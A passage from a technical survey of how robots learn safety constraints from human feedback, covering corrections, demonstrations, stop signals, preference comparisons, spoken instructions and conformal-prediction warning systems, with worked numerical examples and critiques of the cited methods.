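The robot also chooses its questions carefully. It keeps a sample of 16 possible rewards and asks only about pairs of motions that these rewards rank differently, so that a hard cut removes something whatever the answer is. If all the answers are true, the number of questions needed is at most of the order of

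$$\zeta\left(d\log\zeta+\log\frac{\log(1/\eta)}{\delta}\right)\log\frac1\eta$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of comparisons on which the learned reward may disagree with the person, and $\delta$ is the chance that it disagrees on more than that share. $d$ measures how flexible the family of rewards is, and $\zeta$ measures how widely nearly correct rewards can disagree. The bound on the number of questions grows slowly as $\eta$ shrinks, but it leaves out a constant factor, so it doesn't give a specific number. It also doesn't cover false answers, which are the reason for voting. A reward that disagrees with the person in only 1% of comparisons might also disagree in the most dangerous ones.

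Xie and colleagues tested the method with a program that gave the answers and flipped some of them. They compared it with a standard method that fits the reward to all the answers at once. The table shows average scores over five runs on three simulated tasks. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Score with the true reward | Standard method, no errors | Voting, no errors | Standard method, 30% errors | Voting, 30% errors |
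|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 148.6 | 143.3 | 137.8 | 42.8 | 111.3 |
| Walking | 472.9 | 444.4 | 459.4 | 277.0 | 417.2 |
| Humanoid standing up | 210.1 | 107.0 | 134.7 | 69.3 | 106.5 |

Voting helped a lot on the first two tasks when many answers were false, but made little difference when the answers were true. It also did better than the standard method on three harder tasks with 20% errors. The assumed error rate didn't have to be exact. On the walking task with 20% errors, assuming 30% worked about as well as assuming 20%, but assuming no errors made the results much worse.

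The program flipped answers within each batch, and $q$ matched the true error rate, so the errors seem to have been spread evenly, which made the test easier than real use. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being false, a batch of ten would contain more than two false answers 32% of the time. The method would then almost certainly eliminate the right parameter during the 120 batches that the walking task used at this error rate. People who are tired or have misunderstood a question are likely to make several mistakes close together, which is worse still. A larger $q$ would help, but each batch would then remove less of the hypothesis space.

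### What would change for a constraint

The same vote could work with directional corrections, but each correction gives two inequalities, whereas a preference gives one. It would make sense to count the two separately, because the right parameter fails the direction inequality when a correction is reversed and the safe-plan inequality when it is late. The right parameter would then lose one vote for a late "back" but would not be removed.

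The geometry would be harder. The hypothesis space in the original method is always convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose instead that a robot with two weights keeps every parameter that satisfies at least two of three inequalities. If the three boundaries form a triangle around the parameters that satisfy all of them, the robot keeps the triangle and the areas beyond each of its sides, which together make a star. Finding the largest ellipse in a star is not a convex problem, and Khachiyan's inequality applies only to convex regions, so the limit on the number of corrections would need a new proof.

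Collecting the batch is also a problem because corrections arrive while the robot is moving, whereas a person can compare recorded motions without time pressure. With batches of ten, a typical successful drone trial would have changed the constraint only once, and the drone would have flown with its faulty initial constraint until then. Smaller batches would let the robot learn sooner but would tolerate fewer mistakes.

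### Probabilities instead of cuts

A robot can avoid permanent mistakes by always giving each parameter a nonzero probability. Suppose it assumes that people are wrong 5% of the time. After each correction, it multiplies the probability of every parameter that agrees with the correction by 0.95 and of every other parameter by 0.05, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A wrong correction makes the right parameter 19 times less likely relative to a wrong parameter that agrees with it. One later correction that agrees with the right parameter but not the wrong one cancels this out.

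Wang and Fitzgerald use a smoother version of this idea. Their learning rule assumes that a person usually prefers the corrected motion to the one it replaced, and that this preference is more reliable when the difference in value is larger. The correction need not be the best possible motion. They also use the timing of corrections, assuming that the person saw the robot's behaviour get steadily worse before stepping in. A model trained this way predicted the time until the person intervened with an average error of just under a second. That would be too imprecise to correct for lateness in a car, which covers nearly 10 m in that time at 10 m/s. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to control a robot.

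If the robot uses probabilities, a fixed number of corrections can make success likely but can't guarantee it. The robot also needs a reasonable model of human error. If people always object half a second late and the model accounts only for random slips, more corrections will make the robot more confident in the wrong constraint.

Probabilities alone also can't show that every parameter is wrong, because they always rank one parameter above the others, even if it explains the feedback badly. In an early response to this problem, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot estimates how well any of its hypotheses can explain what the person did, and uses that estimate to decide how to learn from it. The paper demonstrates the method on an arm with seven joints, using both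 demonstrations and physical corrections.

This keeps a robot from using its existing features to explain a correction about something else. But if the robot learns less from corrections it can't explain, it may ignore a person pointing out a hazard it has no feature for. For a safety constraint, it would be better for the robot to respond to low confidence by slowing down and asking for help.

Votes could provide a similar test. If people are wrong about 5% of the time, the right parameter should agree with roughly 95 of 100 corrections. If no parameter agrees with more than 70, random mistakes are unlikely to be the reason. A feature may be missing, or the corrections may come from people who want different things.

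### When people disagree about what is safe

Suppose two people supervise the robot in the one-dimensional example. One allows it to move 1.82 m and the other only 1.25 m. The robot plans to move 1.776 m, and the more tolerant person says "back". The robot then treats 1.776 m as safe and removes every value of $\theta$ above 0.563, including the cautious person's 0.8. Neither person has made a mistake, but the cautious one can no longer teach the robot the 1.25 m limit.

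Voting can make this worse. If one in five people wants a wider margin and the robot tolerates 20% errors, it can treat all of that person's corrections as mistakes. This is sensible for accidental corrections, but a diner who wants more distance from a robot is correcting it deliberately. The robot would have to know who gave each correction and learn a separate constraint for each person. Someone would then have to decide whose constraint applies when several people are in the room.

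Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, consider an easier kind of disagreement, in which people want different things from a robot but agree on what is unsafe. Each person's reward is the sum of a personal part and a shared penalty of $-K$ for every unsafe action. If a motion has $L$ steps and the personal reward per step is between $-M$ and $M$, the total personal rewards of two motions differ by at most $2LM$. So if $K>2LM$, everybody prefers every safe motion to every unsafe one, and a single reward learned from unlimited data will rank them that way too.

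The learned reward also reflects people's personal goals. Lin and Brown prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the data, the learned ranking matches that group's ranking exactly. The threshold ranges from half of the data to nearly all of it, depending on the rankings. A robot that uses this reward for a new task may be safe but pursue the majority's goal instead of the new task's goal.

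Their method infers the groups from the data and learns a separate set of behaviours for each. On a new task, the robot can act only by combining these behaviours, all of which should respect the shared idea of safety. In six simulated environments, it committed 2% to 3% as many safety violations as a robot trained only on the task. The results hardly changed when one group supplied ten times as much data as the others.

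The annotators were computer programs that all used the same safety rule. When Lin and Brown flipped some of the programs' answers at random, the robot became less safe but performed its task about as well as before, so the loss of safety would not have shown up in its task performance.

*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) keeps the safety rule fixed while the robot learns from feedback. An engineer writes the rule as a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "always stay out of this area", and the robot learns only how much weight people give to different parts of the task. Mistaken or conflicting preferences can change how the robot does the task, but the safety constraints hold whatever weights it learns. The method works only for rules that an engineer can write down.

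## Constraints learned from demonstrations, stop signals and preferences

A person can also teach a robot a safety constraint without correcting it, by demonstrating the task safely, stopping the robot when it gets into trouble, labelling or comparing recordings of its behaviour, or telling it in words what to avoid. The robot learns something different from each, and the guarantees differ too.

### Cheaper paths that the expert avoided

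A driver who stops 2 m from a wall has shown that 2 m is safe. If a robot knows that the driver wanted to get as close as possible, it can infer that 1.9 m is unsafe, because otherwise the driver would have driven closer. Chou, Berenson and Ozay turn this reasoning into an algorithm in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018). They assume that the robot knows the dynamics and the cost that the expert was minimising. Any path with the same start and goal that obeys the dynamics and has a lower cost than the demonstration must then break the unknown constraint.

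The algorithm finds lower-cost paths by hit-and-run sampling. It divides the space into cells and looks for a map in which every cell on a demonstrated path is safe and every lower-cost path crosses at least one unsafe cell. Usually many maps fit. To test whether a cell is certainly unsafe, the algorithm marks it as safe and checks whether any map still fits. If none does, the cell must be unsafe.

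In one example, a U-shaped obstacle lies in a grid of 25 cells. Each cell could be safe or unsafe, so there are about 33.5 million possible maps. Four demonstrations reduce these to 256 if the robot learns only from the cells they show to be safe, and to three if it also learns from the paths that score better on the task's objective than the demonstrations do. Two cells remain uncertain. More demonstrations can't settle them, because every better-scoring path that crosses one also crosses the other or some other unsafe cell.

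Chou and colleagues prove more generally that the robot can be certain a state is unsafe only if it lies within one step of the edge of the unsafe set, or on the edge itself if motion is continuous. Suppose the car moves at most 10 cm per step. A path that stops at 1.9 m adds only one new position to the demonstration, so 1.9 m must be unsafe. A path that stops at 1.5 m also passes through 1.9 m, which is enough to explain why the driver avoided that path. The robot therefore can't tell whether 1.5 m is itself unsafe.

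The states that the robot has identified as unsafe are therefore only part of the true unsafe set. If it treats all other states as safe, it may enter unsafe ones.

Knowing the form of the constraint helps a lot. If the constraint is known to be a minimum gap, ruling out 1.9 m also rules out 1.5 m. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) uses this to compute two sets of states, those that are safe under every constraint of the assumed form that fits the demonstrations, and those that are unsafe under every such constraint. If the assumed form is right, both sets are correct, so a planner can stay in the safe one. In a simulation, two demonstrations were enough to recover the limits on a drone's three rotation rates exactly, although the researchers had chosen them to be informative.

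The guarantee fails if the assumed form is too simple, for example if the robot uses two boxes to describe an obstacle that needs three. This is another case of misspecification, and it may not show up in the data because the demonstrations may never go near the part of the obstacle that the boxes leave out.

Both methods also depend on knowing what the expert wanted. If a driver stopped at 2 m to leave room for opening the boot, the robot would learn a false constraint. The expert doesn't have to be perfect, though. When people steered a simulated car, Chou and colleagues treated a path as certainly unsafe only if its cost was at least 10% lower than the demonstration's. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) does not require known dynamics. It learns a local model of them from the demonstrations and analyses how errors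 in this model affect the constraint.

### Mixing safe demonstrations

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, need to know neither the dynamics nor what the demonstrators wanted. Their constraint limits an average over many runs:

$$J(\pi)=\varphi^{\top}f(\pi)\le \xi$$

Here $\pi$ is a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, and $f(\pi)$ lists each feature's average total over a run, with later steps counting for less. The weights $\varphi$ and the limit $\xi$ are unknown, and there may be several such limits.

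Suppose two demonstrators have safe policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Before each run, the robot picks $\pi_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise picks $\pi_2$. Its average totals are then a mixture of theirs, and so is its cost:

$$J(\pi_{\text{mix}})=\lambda J(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)J(\pi_2)\le \xi$$

The mixture is safe whatever the weights are. Any other policy with the same average totals is also safe, because the constraint depends only on those totals. With more demonstrations, the robot can use any policy whose average totals lie in the *convex hull* of the demonstrations' totals, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

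For example, a delivery robot might have two features, the seconds it spends close to people and the seconds it spends above walking pace. One demonstrator averages 2 and 10 seconds per trip, and another averages 8 and 4. A new route that averages 5 and 7 is halfway between them, so it must be safe. If the hidden rule is that the seconds close to people plus half the seconds above walking pace may not exceed 10, the demonstrators score 7 and 10 and the new route scores 8.5.

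A route that averages 4 and 4 would score only 6, but the robot isn't allowed to use it because it isn't on the line between the two demonstrations. This route has less of both features than the halfway route, but the robot has no information that less is better. Lindner and colleagues prove that this caution is necessary, because for any policy outside the convex hull, some constraint fits all the demonstrations and forbids that policy.

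This is the clearest case of a learned set that lies inside the true safe set, so the robot is never less cautious than the true constraint requires. Further safe demonstrations can only enlarge the learned set. But the proof holds only if the features can represent the danger. Suppose one driver passes a tree on the left, another passes it on the right, and the only feature is the car's sideways position. Driving straight into the tree has the same average position as a mixture of the two drivers, so the learned set includes it. Adding a feature that counts crashes rules it out, because both drivers score zero on that feature and every policy in the learned set must then score zero too.

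Lindner and colleagues included such a feature when they tested the method on a simulated road junction, so the car didn't have to learn what a crash was. With about 200 computer-generated demonstrations, it drove safely and well. It could also go straight on safely after learning from left and right turns. When the optimiser found no policy in the learned set, the car stood still before the junction.

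The proof also assumes that the robot knows the demonstrators' true averages. If it has to estimate them from recordings, it may exceed the limits slightly, and Lindner and colleagues calculate how many recordings would keep this excess small. With ten features, three limits, 200 demonstrators and a discount factor of 0.9, keeping it below 0.1 with 95% probability would take about 47,000 recordings per demonstrator in the worst case. Even if far fewer are enough in practice, a few dozen could easily miss a crash that happens once in a thousand trips.

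A model predictive controller has to check whether the next second of motion is acceptable, so it can't directly use a constraint that only limits the average over whole runs.

### The wall or the braking distance

Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, a common family of methods called *inverse constraint learning* recovers the backward reachable tube (the states from which failure is unavoidable) instead of the failure set. Under those conditions, a robot that watches careful drivers would learn the states from which it can't avoid hitting a wall, rather than just where the wall is.

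Suppose a driver can brake at 5 m/s² and cares only about not hitting a wall. This driver will never be 8 m from the wall while approaching it at 10 m/s, because stopping from that speed takes 10 m. A second driver with the same brakes, whose rule is to stay at least $v^2/10$ metres away at speed $v$, will never be there either. Both rules allow exactly the same safe trajectories, so the two drivers' best driving is the same, and no number of demonstrations can show which rule a driver is following.

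The full proof compares the expert with a learner that has the same goal but no constraint. Both act with some randomness. The learner therefore visits every state sometimes, while the expert visits every state except those in the tube. The algorithm then trains a classifier to tell their states apart, and the best possible classifier gives each state the score

$$\hat c(s)=\ln\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

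where $\rho$ measures how often each of them visits the state. The score is infinite wherever the expert never goes, which is exactly the tube. For the car at 10 m/s, it is infinite at 8 m and finite at 12 m.

This is consistent with the earlier result of Chou and colleagues. Their algorithm classifies a state as certainly unsafe only if it is unsafe under every explanation that fits the data, and the failure set alone is always one of those explanations. The algorithm can therefore never classify a state in the tube but outside the failure set as certainly unsafe. Two methods can learn different sets from the same driving data, so users need to know which set they have.

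Qadri and colleagues tested their result on their agile and less agile simulated vehicles. The experts were trained policies that knew where the obstacle was, and they gave demonstrations for about 200 start and goal pairs. The learned constraints looked similar to the tubes computed from the true obstacle. For the agile vehicle, the tube was hardly larger than the obstacle. Since many earlier studies used agile systems, this may explain why researchers commonly assumed they were recovering the failure set.

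The researchers attribute the errors to places where the experts had rarely driven. The theorem requires an expert who visits every safe state, which real drivers don't do. If nobody ever drives fast within 30 m of the wall, the algorithm may classify doing so as unsafe. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), which builds on this result to train barrier functions, also warns that missing demonstrations can make the learned constraint too conservative.

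### Giving the constraint to another robot

A tube learned from one car depends on that car's brakes, so a constraint that gives recursive feasibility for that car may not do so for one with weaker brakes. Suppose a robot learns $d\ge v^2/10$ from an expert's car that brakes at 5 m/s², but the robot can brake at only 2.5 m/s². The robot needs 20 m to stop from 10 m/s. If it plans one second ahead and requires each plan to end in a state that satisfies the learned constraint, it will accept plans that lead to a crash. From 15 m away at 10 m/s, a second of full braking takes it to 6.25 m at 7.5 m/s. The learned constraint requires only about 5.6 m at that speed, so the robot accepts the plan even though it can't stop in time.

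A planner that looked far enough ahead would avoid the problem, because it would predict that the weaker car must eventually break the learned constraint unless it starts braking at least $v^2/5$ metres away, which is the right distance for its own brakes. If a more agile robot can't escape from a state, a less agile one can't either, so the less agile robot loses nothing by staying out. Qadri and colleagues write that a robot would be too cautious if it used a constraint learned from a somewhat more agile one, but this doesn't follow from their own analysis.

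They are right about the opposite case. If the expert had the worn brakes and the robot has good ones, the robot will stay 20 m away at 10 m/s when 10 m would be enough. This is safe but wasteful, and in a tight space the robot may find no allowed route.

Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from several systems with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. For the two cars, this would give the smaller tube, $d<v^2/10$, which is still larger than the wall itself. The learned constraint gets close to the wall only if one of the systems can stop almost instantly.

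The constraint of Lindner and colleagues is easier to transfer. It limits totals, such as the seconds spent close to people, and those limits don't depend on the robot's brakes. In their simulation, a constraint learned among very defensive drivers kept the car safe among very aggressive ones, whereas copying the demonstrators' policies did not. The robot still has to predict its own totals under the new conditions.

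### What a stop signal reveals

In the cutting method of Xie and colleagues, the robot learns nothing from an emergency stop. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, learn from it by modelling when people press stop:

$$P(\text{stop}\mid s,\pi)=1-\exp\Big(-\alpha\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big)$$

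The sum is the danger the person expects if the robot continues from state $s$ with its policy $\pi$. The function $c$ gives the danger of each step, $\alpha$ sets how readily the person stops the robot, and $\gamma$ (unrelated here to the logarithmic penalty) sets how far ahead they look. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and, ten steps from now, the robot will certainly hit a hazard whose danger is 1. A person with $\gamma=0.8$ has a 10% chance of pressing stop now, compared with 52% for a person with $\gamma=0.97$.

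The robot treats $c$ as a weighted sum of features and uses Bayes' rule to estimate the weights. A run without a stop also counts as evidence, since it suggests the robot was not heading for danger. In a simulation with five hazards, a robot that learned this way collected about five times as much reward as the best of three robots that had never learned about the hazards. The robot is not guaranteed to avoid the hazards.

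That simulation used the formula itself as the teacher. To test whether the formula matches human behavior, Poletti and colleagues asked 100 volunteers to watch nine videos of a robot and say when they would stop it. They show results for four videos, and for three of these the formula came close to the typical human stopping time. But $\gamma$ could be set to the best value for each video, whereas a robot would have to use one value chosen in advance.

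Xie and colleagues say that their method is, to their knowledge, the first to learn safety constraints from human feedback. That claim is too broad, because Poletti and colleagues had published a year earlier. However, Poletti and colleagues' robot learned only from simulated stops, and they had no counterpart to Xie and colleagues' convergence theorem. A narrower claim about directional corrections and model predictive control would be easier to defend.

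Stop signals can also set the threshold of a warning system through conformal prediction, which provides a statistical guarantee.

### Labels and comparisons

People can also judge recorded runs, most simply by labelling each whole run "safe" or "unsafe". It is then hard to work out which moment made a run unsafe. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) writes the probability that a run is safe as a product with one factor for each step. If the factors are 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 1, the probability is 0.45, and the third step accounts for most of the drop. No factor can exceed one, so a later action cannot make an unsafe run safe.

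Their robot then looks for a policy under which at least 90% of runs are safe. This is a much weaker requirement than a constraint that every plan must satisfy. The labels in their experiments came from a script and contained no errors.

A person can also say which of two runs was safer. The usual way to learn from such answers is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each run $\tau$ an estimated cost $\hat C(\tau)$ and assumes that people are more likely to prefer a run the lower its cost is compared with the other's:

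$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_2)-\hat C(\tau_1)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (ICML 2026) explain why a preference model that uses $\sigma$ can underestimate risk. The model learns to rank runs, but a limit on the average cost also depends on how much worse the bad runs are.

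Suppose a policy's average cost may not exceed 20. Eight of ten runs have a cost of 10 and two have a cost of 80, so the true average is 24. A model might give the eight runs a score of −0.3 and the two bad ones a score of 1, where anything above zero means unsafe. It ranks every pair and labels every run correctly, but its average score is −0.04, so the policy appears safe.

Li and colleagues guard against this with a *dead zone* of width $\delta$. For unsafe runs, they replace the training loss $-\ln\sigma(\hat C)$ with $-\ln\sigma(\hat C-\delta)$, which pushes the scores of these runs further above zero. If $\delta$ is 1 and the scores of the two unsafe runs rise from 1 to 2, the average score becomes 0.16 and the policy no longer appears safe.

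From the same starting point, training with the dead zone provably always gives unsafe runs higher scores than training without it, but the proof doesn't show that the scores end up high enough. In tests, the robot became too cautious with $\delta=2$, and the improvement was small with $\delta=0.1$. The method therefore adjusts $\delta$ during training by comparing the predicted share of unsafe runs with the share that people label as unsafe. This check can miss the original problem. In the example above, the model correctly predicted that 20% of the runs were unsafe, even when its average was wrong.

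The guard worked well in simulated navigation tasks. The table gives the average true cost after training.

| Task | Limit | Robot that knows the true cost | Standard preference model | With the dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Pushing an object | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Pressing a button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

Li and colleagues assume that people's answers contain no mistakes or contradictions, which is unlikely given how people correct robots in practice.

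In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (AAMAS 2026), Gong, Varakantham and Kumar learn a policy directly from a fixed set of recordings, without learning a cost. People say which of two recordings does the task better and label each one as safe or unsafe. The policy must fit the preferences and classify the safety labels correctly with at least a chosen average probability.

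This avoids the errors that build up when a method first learns a cost and then optimises against it. In driving tasks with feedback from real people, the policy completed more of the task and behaved safely more often than an earlier method that learned separate reward and cost models. But the new method's safety condition applies to the recordings, so it doesn't limit what the robot does in a new situation. The method also provides no explicit constraint for an engineer to inspect or a model predictive controller to enforce.

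### Telling the robot in words

Speaking takes the least effort, and several systems let a person change a controller's safety margins with a sentence. Miyaoka, Inoue and Nii (2023), in *ChatMPC*, simulate a cleaning robot that has to avoid vases and toys. For each obstacle, the controller requires

$$h_{k+1}\ge(1-\gamma)\,h_k,\qquad h=(\text{distance})^2-0.5^2$$

where $k$ counts time steps of 0.2 s. The robot may not come closer than 0.5 units, and $\gamma$ limits how quickly it may use up the remaining margin. A language model sorts each sentence into one of four classes. "Separate from the vase" halves $\gamma$ for vases, and "You don't have to be so careful about the toy" doubles it for toys.

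Both values start at 0.4, which lets a robot 2 units from an obstacle get as close as 0.74 units one second later. After the sentence about the vase, the robot must still be at least 1.22 units from the vase one second later. After the sentence about the toy, it can get to almost exactly 0.5 units from the toy in the same time. In the simulation, the robot's path moved away from the vase and towards the toy, as intended.

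However, the person has changed only how fast the robot may approach. Given enough time, the robot can still come within 0.5 units of the vase, which may not be what the person meant by "separate". The published rule also puts no upper limit on $\gamma$, so a careless instruction can remove the protection that the fixed distance should give the toy. Asking twice for less care about the toy would raise $\gamma$ to 1.6, which would make the right-hand side of the inequality negative and allow the robot to drive into the toy. Capping $\gamma$ at 1 would prevent this.

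Newer systems handle a wider range of instructions. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) uses a large language model to fill in a short form with the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance and speed limits. A camera system finds the object. A filter based on model predictive control then checks each command by simulating possible motions, and overrides the command if the margin becomes too small. If an instruction is ambiguous, the language model can ask for clarification.

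The completed form is easy to check because it states explicit limits, such as staying 0.25 m away from cars. But for an instruction such as "be extra careful near stairs", the language model has to choose the numbers, and nothing guarantees that they match what the person meant. Feng and colleagues also say that they can't formally guarantee continued safety, because the filter looks only a short way ahead and tries random motions. They expect this to matter little for a slow robot that can stop within a few steps. They tested the system in simulation and on real hardware.

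*Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) gives the language model more influence by having it design the safe set from the person's instructions and revise it between runs using data on the controller's performance. According to the paper, this can correct mistaken information from the person. That would help if someone misjudged how slippery a floor was, but if they simply wanted more distance, there would be no mistake to correct.

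### How the kinds of feedback compare

The table includes the directional corrections of Xie and colleagues for comparison.

| Feedback | Burden on the person | What the robot recovers | Guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional corrections (Xie and colleagues) | Watching the robot and correcting it in time | Weights of a constraint on each plan | A limited number of corrections, if they meet the assumptions | One wrong correction can remove the right answer |
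| Demonstrations compared with cheaper paths (Chou and colleagues) | A few nearly optimal demonstrations | States that are certainly unsafe, and certainly safe ones if the form is known | Both sets are correct if the cost, dynamics and form are right | The robot must know what the expert wanted |
| Mixtures of demonstrations (Lindner and colleagues) | Many varied, safe demonstrations | A set of safe policies | The set lies inside the true safe set | It limits only averages and needs the right features |
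| Inverse constraint learning (Qadri and colleagues) | Demonstrations that cover all safe states | The backward reachable tube of the demonstrator's machine | Exact with a perfect solver and full coverage | The tube may be wrong for another machine |
| Stop signals (Poletti and colleagues) | Watching the robot and pressing stop | Probable weights for the danger of each step | None | It relies on a model of when people press stop |
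| Labels and comparisons (Li and colleagues) | Judging recordings, and some new runs during training | A cost and a limit on its average | Higher scores for unsafe runs than without the dead zone | The average risk can still be too low |
| Labels and comparisons, without a cost (Gong and colleagues) | Judging recordings | A policy | None for new situations | There is no constraint to inspect |
| Instructions (Miyaoka and colleagues; Feng and colleagues) | A sentence | Approach rates, distances and speed limits | None that the numbers match the person's meaning | Words are vague about amounts |

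## Statistical guarantees, and how they weaken once the controller uses them

An emergency stop marks a state that a person considered unsafe, though it doesn't show which way the robot should have moved. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), Feldman, Vincent and colleagues build a warning system from such states and prove an upper limit on its *miss rate*, the share of unsafe runs in which it gives no warning. Unlike Poletti and colleagues, they don't need a formula for when people press stop. But when they turned the same kind of data into a constraint for a model predictive controller, a simulated drone still crashed in about a third of its flights.

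### Building the warning system

A person watches recordings of the robot and stops each one when the robot seems to become unsafe. The system stores the robot's state at each stop. While the robot is running, the system raises an alarm if the current state is within a threshold distance $r$ of any stored state. The states that set off the alarm make up the *suspect region*.

*Conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets thresholds from past examples, supplies the value of $r$. For each of the $N$ stored states, the system computes the distance to the nearest of the others. It sorts these distances and sets $r$ to the $k$-th smallest, where

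$$k=\lceil(1-\epsilon)(N+1)\rceil$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the miss rate the user will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 25 stored states and a miss rate of 20%, $0.8\times 26=20.8$, so the threshold is the 21st smallest distance.

The guarantee comes from a ranking argument. Suppose the person stops one more run of the same robot on the same kind of task. Nothing distinguishes the state where they stop it from the 25 earlier ones, so its nearest-neighbour distance is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to 26th. The suspect region contains the new state if its distance ranks among the first 21, which has probability 21/26, or about 81%.

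Strictly, the argument requires the new state to count as a possible neighbour of the other 25, which could shorten some of their distances. Feldman and colleagues leave the new state out so that they can compute the threshold in advance. Leaving it out can only make the threshold larger, so the guarantee still holds. They also prove that the region contains at most about 88% of new unsafe states on average, so it is not much more cautious than the user asked for. The usual version of conformal prediction needs separate examples to set the threshold, but here all 25 states both define the region and set its size, which helps when unsafe runs are scarce.

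For example, suppose a person has stopped a delivery robot five times as it approached a wall, at 60, 70, 75, 90 and 130 cm. The nearest-neighbour distances are 10, 5, 5, 15 and 40 cm. For a miss rate of one in three, $k$ is 4, so the threshold is 15 cm. The suspect region runs from 45 to 105 cm and from 115 to 145 cm, with a gap in between. It also leaves out everything closer than 45 cm because the person never let the robot get that close.

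States from safe runs can correct such a region. Feldman and colleagues subtract the squared distance to the nearest safe state from the squared distance to the nearest unsafe one, then apply the same threshold rule to the difference. If the delivery robot has recorded one safe state, at 200 cm, the suspect region becomes everything closer than about 91 cm. The region still leaves out the stop at 130 cm, but the accepted miss rate of one in three allows this omission. With more dimensions, the region becomes a union of flat-sided shapes, which a planner can treat as obstacles.

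### What a 20% miss rate means

If a share $\beta$ of all runs become unsafe, then at most $\epsilon\beta$ become unsafe without an alarm. In the main simulation by Feldman and colleagues, 52% of a drone's flights ended in a collision. With a miss rate of $\epsilon = 20\%$, at most 10.4% of all flights would end in a collision without an alarm.

The number of stored states limits how small a miss rate the method can certify, because $k$ cannot be larger than $N$. With 25 states, the smallest is 1/26, or about 3.8%. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* describes an earlier warning system that similarly requires about $1/\epsilon$ examples.

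Certifying a given rate of unwarned failures takes about the same number of runs whether the robot fails often or rarely. If a person watches $P$ runs, about $\beta P$ of them become unsafe, so the smallest miss rate that can be certified is roughly $1/(\beta P)$. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives the smallest certifiable share of unwarned failures among all runs, about $1/P$. Certifying at most one unwarned failure in 10,000 runs therefore requires someone to watch about 10,000 runs. Even that rate may be too high for machinery that can injure people.

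The 20% is also an average over all the data sets the person might have collected, but an engineer has only one. In the usual version of conformal prediction, a threshold at the 21st of 25 scores gives a true miss rate above 20% for 42% of data sets, and above 30% for 9%. Feldman and colleagues simulated their own version 1,000 times and found a similar kind of spread around the target, which narrowed with more data.

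An engineer can instead ask for a guarantee about one particular data set. For example, using the 24th smallest score gives a 97% chance that the true miss rate is at most 20%, but the larger region will cause more false alarms. These figures come from the binomial distribution. Coppola and Mazo (2025) examine its connection to such guarantees in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*.

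The guarantee does not limit false alarms at all. A system that always sounds the alarm has a miss rate of zero.

The theorem doesn't guarantee an early warning either. The proof uses the fact that a run ends when the person stops it. If the alarm never goes off, it was also silent in that final state, and conformal prediction limits how often that happens. An alarm that first goes off in the final state therefore counts as a success. If a passenger would press stop when the car is 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s, an alarm at that moment satisfies the theorem, and the car still crashes. In practice the suspect region extends some distance around the stored states, so the alarm may come earlier, but nothing guarantees how much earlier.

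The guarantee also depends on who stopped the runs. If two people supervise, Feldman and colleagues suggest building a region from each person's stops and checking whether it contains the expected share of the other person's stops. If it does, the data can be pooled. If not, the system can keep both regions and raise an alarm in either, which preserves the miss-rate guarantee for both people. This handles disagreement better than the cutting method of Xie and colleagues, in which one person's "back" can permanently rule out another person's limit.

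### Tests of the warning system

In the first test, a model predictive controller flew a simulated quadcopter across a room with four obstacles that were missing from its planner. The state had nine numbers, for position, orientation and velocity. The simulator ended a flight when the quadcopter collided, so the stored states were actual collisions and involved no human judgement. After learning from 25 collisions with $\epsilon=20\%$, the system monitored 50 new flights. The alarm went off often, as expected with such a bad controller, and none of the flights ended in a collision.

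Feldman and colleagues then repeated the procedure 20 times with new data and 500 test flights. The share of flights that crashed without a warning stayed within $\epsilon\beta$ for every miss rate they tried. They also compared the method with a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network. The random forest did about as well, but only when they gave the rare unsafe examples extra weight. The other two raised more false alarms for the same miss rate.

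The second test did use a human judge. A neural network steered a simulated drone through a gate from camera images, and one of the researchers watched 200 flights and stopped 45 that seemed unlikely to make it through. The system compressed each image to 400 numbers before measuring distances. It stayed within the chosen miss rate on average with every compression method tried. Simple methods gave the fewest false alarms because there was too little data to train a more complex one.

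These tests support the theorem under the conditions it assumes. The same controller produced the training and test flights, and in the gate test the same person judged both.

### When the failures move

The ranking argument fails if new unsafe states come from a different distribution from the stored ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, work out how much coverage this can cost, and Feldman and colleagues apply their result to the suspect region $C(\epsilon)$:

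$$\Pr\big[x_{\text{new}}\in C(\epsilon)\big]\ \ge\ 1-\epsilon-\frac{N}{N+1}\,(2d-d^2)$$

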